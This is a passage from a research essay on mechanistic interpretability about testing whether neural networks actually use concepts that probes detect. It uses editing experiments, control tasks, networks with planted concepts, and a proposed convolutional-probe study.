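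Graded tests can fail for concepts that a network does use. The days of the week seem to work as seven separate states, so an edit halfway from one day to the next may do nothing. Physically moving a cup closer changes the camera image in many ways, so we shouldn't expect an edit to only the network's representation of distance to have exactly the same effect.

### Predicting something new

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network partly as being able to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, from knowledge of its mechanisms. An edit should therefore work on inputs, and ideally on behaviours, that were not used to fit it. For example, an edit to distance that was fitted to slow the robot down should also make the gripper open earlier. An edit that only produces slow movements would not change when the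 gripper opens.

Recent results on MIB show why this matters for nonlinear edits. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report on two new methods that add nonlinear steps to DAS. One task was to change what Llama-3.1 8B treats as a city's continent, country or language. Averaged over layers, the success rates were, in percent:

| Method | Continent | Country | Language |
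|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 75 | 58 | 63 |
| DAS with a simple nonlinear function | 84 | 70 | 72 |
| DAS with a hidden layer as well | 83 | 70 | 72 |

The gain over DAS is substantial, but Arad and colleagues say that more controls are needed to show that the concept is in the model rather than learned by the map. Nonlinear maps have succeeded on untrained models before, so the obvious control is to run the same methods on an untrained copy. Testing a new behaviour would also help. A map fitted on "Paris is in the country of" should also change the answer to "Paris is the largest city in". The hidden layer adds nothing here, though one would expect it to help if Llama stored these concepts in a complicated nonlinear way.

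A network can also use a concept for one purpose only. Failure on a second behaviour then limits the explanation without refuting it.

### Tasks that don't need the concept

Researchers can also train a network on a task where the concept is useless and test how well a probe reads it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, did this with networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some networks only on pairs in which both sentences were in the past tense, so tense could not help with any judgement. A probe with one hidden layer read tense with 82.8% accuracy from one kind of network trained this way, and with 82.9% accuracy from the same kind trained on equally many ordinary pairs. Guessing would give 50%.

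Most of that information came from pretrained word vectors, which already encoded grammar. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, both figures fell to between 63% and 64%.

The experiment shows that a network can hold a concept it had no reason to learn, but it doesn't quite show that the network's output is insensitive to tense. If every training sentence is in the past tense, training neither rewards nor penalises responding to tense, so a present-tense sentence might well change the network's answer. The automatic labels also matched the original ones for only 89% of sentences, so some of the training sentences were probably in the present tense.

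Their synthetic task avoids this problem. A network reads two strings of letters and judges whether they start with the same letter, "a" or "b", which is equivalent to computing the product $ab$. Half of the strings also contain a "c" at a random later position, which is irrelevant to the answer. Responding to the "c" would cause more errors, so training should discourage it. A probe could still detect the "c" with accuracy far above chance, though less well in smaller networks.

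A network like this is most useful as a control that has the same architecture and inputs as the network under study but performs a task to which the concept is irrelevant. If removing or editing the concept affects the control just as much, the test is measuring something other than use.

### Networks with known contents

All of these tests can fail, so researchers should try them on a network where the right answer is known. Networks A and B are tiny examples, with weights chosen by hand. To make larger ones, researchers can compile a program into a network's weights or train a network to follow a given algorithm.

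Mueller and colleagues trained a model to use a known set of internal connections when completing sentences about two people. They then scored methods for finding such connections by AUROC. The best method got 0.81, and random guessing got 0.44. Testing each connection directly, by replacing its value with one from another input, got only 0.28, although it was among the best methods on GPT-2 by the benchmark's main measure. The researchers suggest that the direct test had too few examples, or that testing connections one at a time misses their combined effects. Without known connections to check against, it would have been easy to trust the direct test most.

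In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) planted a concept in image models whose importance they could vary. They added the dark circle of a microscope lens to between 0% and 90% of melanoma photographs and trained a skin-cancer classifier on each version. The more often the circle accompanied melanoma, the more the classifier relied on it.

They then tested the clean classifier, which had never seen the circle, on photographs in which the circle was correlated with melanoma. The stronger the correlation, the more importance a linear probe assigned to the circle, up to 12% of the total for all concepts. The clean classifier can't have learned to rely on the circle, so the probe presumably predicted it from the classifier's representation of melanoma. The researchers' own method, which divides the variance of each layer among all the concepts at once, attributed less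 than 1% to the circle in the last two layers. But that method is linear, so it counts a nonlinear concept as unexplained variance. Also, a concept's share of the variance in a middle layer isn't the same as its effect on the output.

In a 2026 puzzle from BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, a small network trained on ordinary text represents one concept nonlinearly. The network detects eight things in a short text, such as whether it mentions a food, a colour or a country, each with over 95% accuracy. In one layer of 64 units, linear probes read seven of them almost perfectly. For the eighth, countries, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.49, and a probe with a hidden layer had 0.99.

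The form of the concept "country" was found by testing increasingly complicated guesses. It didn't match any simple combination of two other concepts. Texts that mention a country lay closer to the centre of the activations, but the length of the activation gave an AUROC of only 0.79. A polynomial of degree 2 reached 0.97, and nearly all of its success came from one direction, close to the direction for food. The square of the food reading alone gave 0.98.

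In simplified numbers, suppose the food reading can be $-3$, $-1$, $1$ or $3$. The text mentions food if the reading is positive, and a country if it is close to zero ($-1$ or $1$). No single threshold separates $-1$ and $1$ from $-3$ and $3$, so a linear probe for country fails.

The puzzle's design largely settles whether the network uses the country information. Later layers receive only this layer's output and report countries correctly, so they must get the information from it. Decoding can't show whether they do so through the food reading, but changing that reading can test it. If they do, changing it from $3$ to $1$ should make the network report a country while still reporting food, and changing it from $3$ to $-3$ should change the food answer but not the country answer.

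A test should be trusted on other concepts only if it works on planted ones, though it can still fail because networks may learn codes that nobody thought to plant.

### The missing experiment for convolutional probes

The Sokoban studies edited what their probes read, but those probes were linear. The work on position and depth in image models used wider or deeper probes, but didn't set the concepts to chosen values. An experiment that combined those wider or deeper probes with editing could run in two stages.

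One test would train sixty small convolutional networks on the same set of ordinary photographs, each stamped with three small patches that are independently light or dark at random. The left and right patches are close together, and the third is further away. Twenty networks would be trained to detect whether the left and right patches match, twenty whether the left patch is light, and twenty whether the third patch is light. Rane and colleagues trained 90 small image networks for one of their tests, so this is feasible. The networks should have no connections that skip layers, so that no information can bypass an edit.

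At every layer, convolutional probes read the left patch, the right patch and whether the two match. For the match, a linear probe and a probe with a hidden layer get the same window, wide enough to cover both patches, and neither may be more powerful than the network's remaining layers. The baselines are the same probes trained on the pixels, on untrained copies of the networks and with shuffled labels. The layers of interest are those where the probe with a hidden layer clearly outperforms the linear one and probes on the trained networks beat the baselines.

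The edits follow the gradient of the probes but stay close to natural activations. Two edits change the match, one by way of each patch, while holding the reading of the other patch fixed. Another changes both patches and leaves the match alone. The networks' answers should respond as follows:

| Edit | "Do they match?" | "Is the left one light?" | "Is the third one light?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left patch only | changes | changes | stays the same |
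| Right patch only | changes | stays the same | stays the same |
| Left and right patches | stays the same | changes | stays the same |

The answers about the third patch show how often an edit has a spurious effect, and random edits of the same size give a second estimate. The researchers can also render every photograph with any combination of patches, and the network's answer to the rendered image shows what a perfect edit would do. They can use patches of intermediate brightness for the graded version of the test, and photographs and patch positions not used to train the probes as the new inputs.

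The last test should remove the match until newly trained, larger probes can't read it from the edited layer or later ones. The control should remove the same number of dimensions from those that carry the third patch. Removing the match should harm the first group of networks more than the control does. It may also harm the second group if it happens to work by altering information about the left patch, so several different removals are necessary.

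If the tests sort the planted networks correctly, researchers can run them with the same settings on a pretrained network, for a concept that nobody planted. In a network that outlines objects, a good candidate is which side of an edge belongs to the nearer object. Let $a$ be $+1$ if the left side of the edge is lighter and $-1$ otherwise, and let $b$ be $+1$ if the nearer object is lighter than what lies behind it and $-1$ otherwise. The nearer object is then on the left exactly when $ab = +1$. Reading this concept from a layer that holds only $a$ and $b$ would require a nonlinear probe, though whether real networks have such a layer is unknown. Computer-generated scenes would supply the labels and the images for comparison.

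If the network uses the side, changing it by way of either $a$ or $b$ should move the outline to the other side of the edge. Changing both, which amounts to swapping light and dark, should leave the outline in place. Before seeing the results, the researchers should fix how large an effect counts, for instance at least half that of the rendered image and more than 95% of the effects in networks where the concept is noise. The possible outcomes would then mean different things:

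| What happens to the outline | What follows |
|---|---|
| It moves by either route and stays put when both parts change | The network uses the side of the edge |
| It moves by one route only | The network uses that part, or something correlated with it |
| It doesn't move, but the same edits worked on the planted networks | The side is recoverable, with no sign of use at this layer |
| It doesn't move, and the edits failed on the planted networks too | The test was too weak to show anything |

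The third outcome would be more convincing if the edits also failed at every later layer and linear probes could not read the side at any of those layers. The network might still use the side for something other than outlines, so the researchers should choose in advance a second behaviour to test, such as judging which of two objects is nearer.
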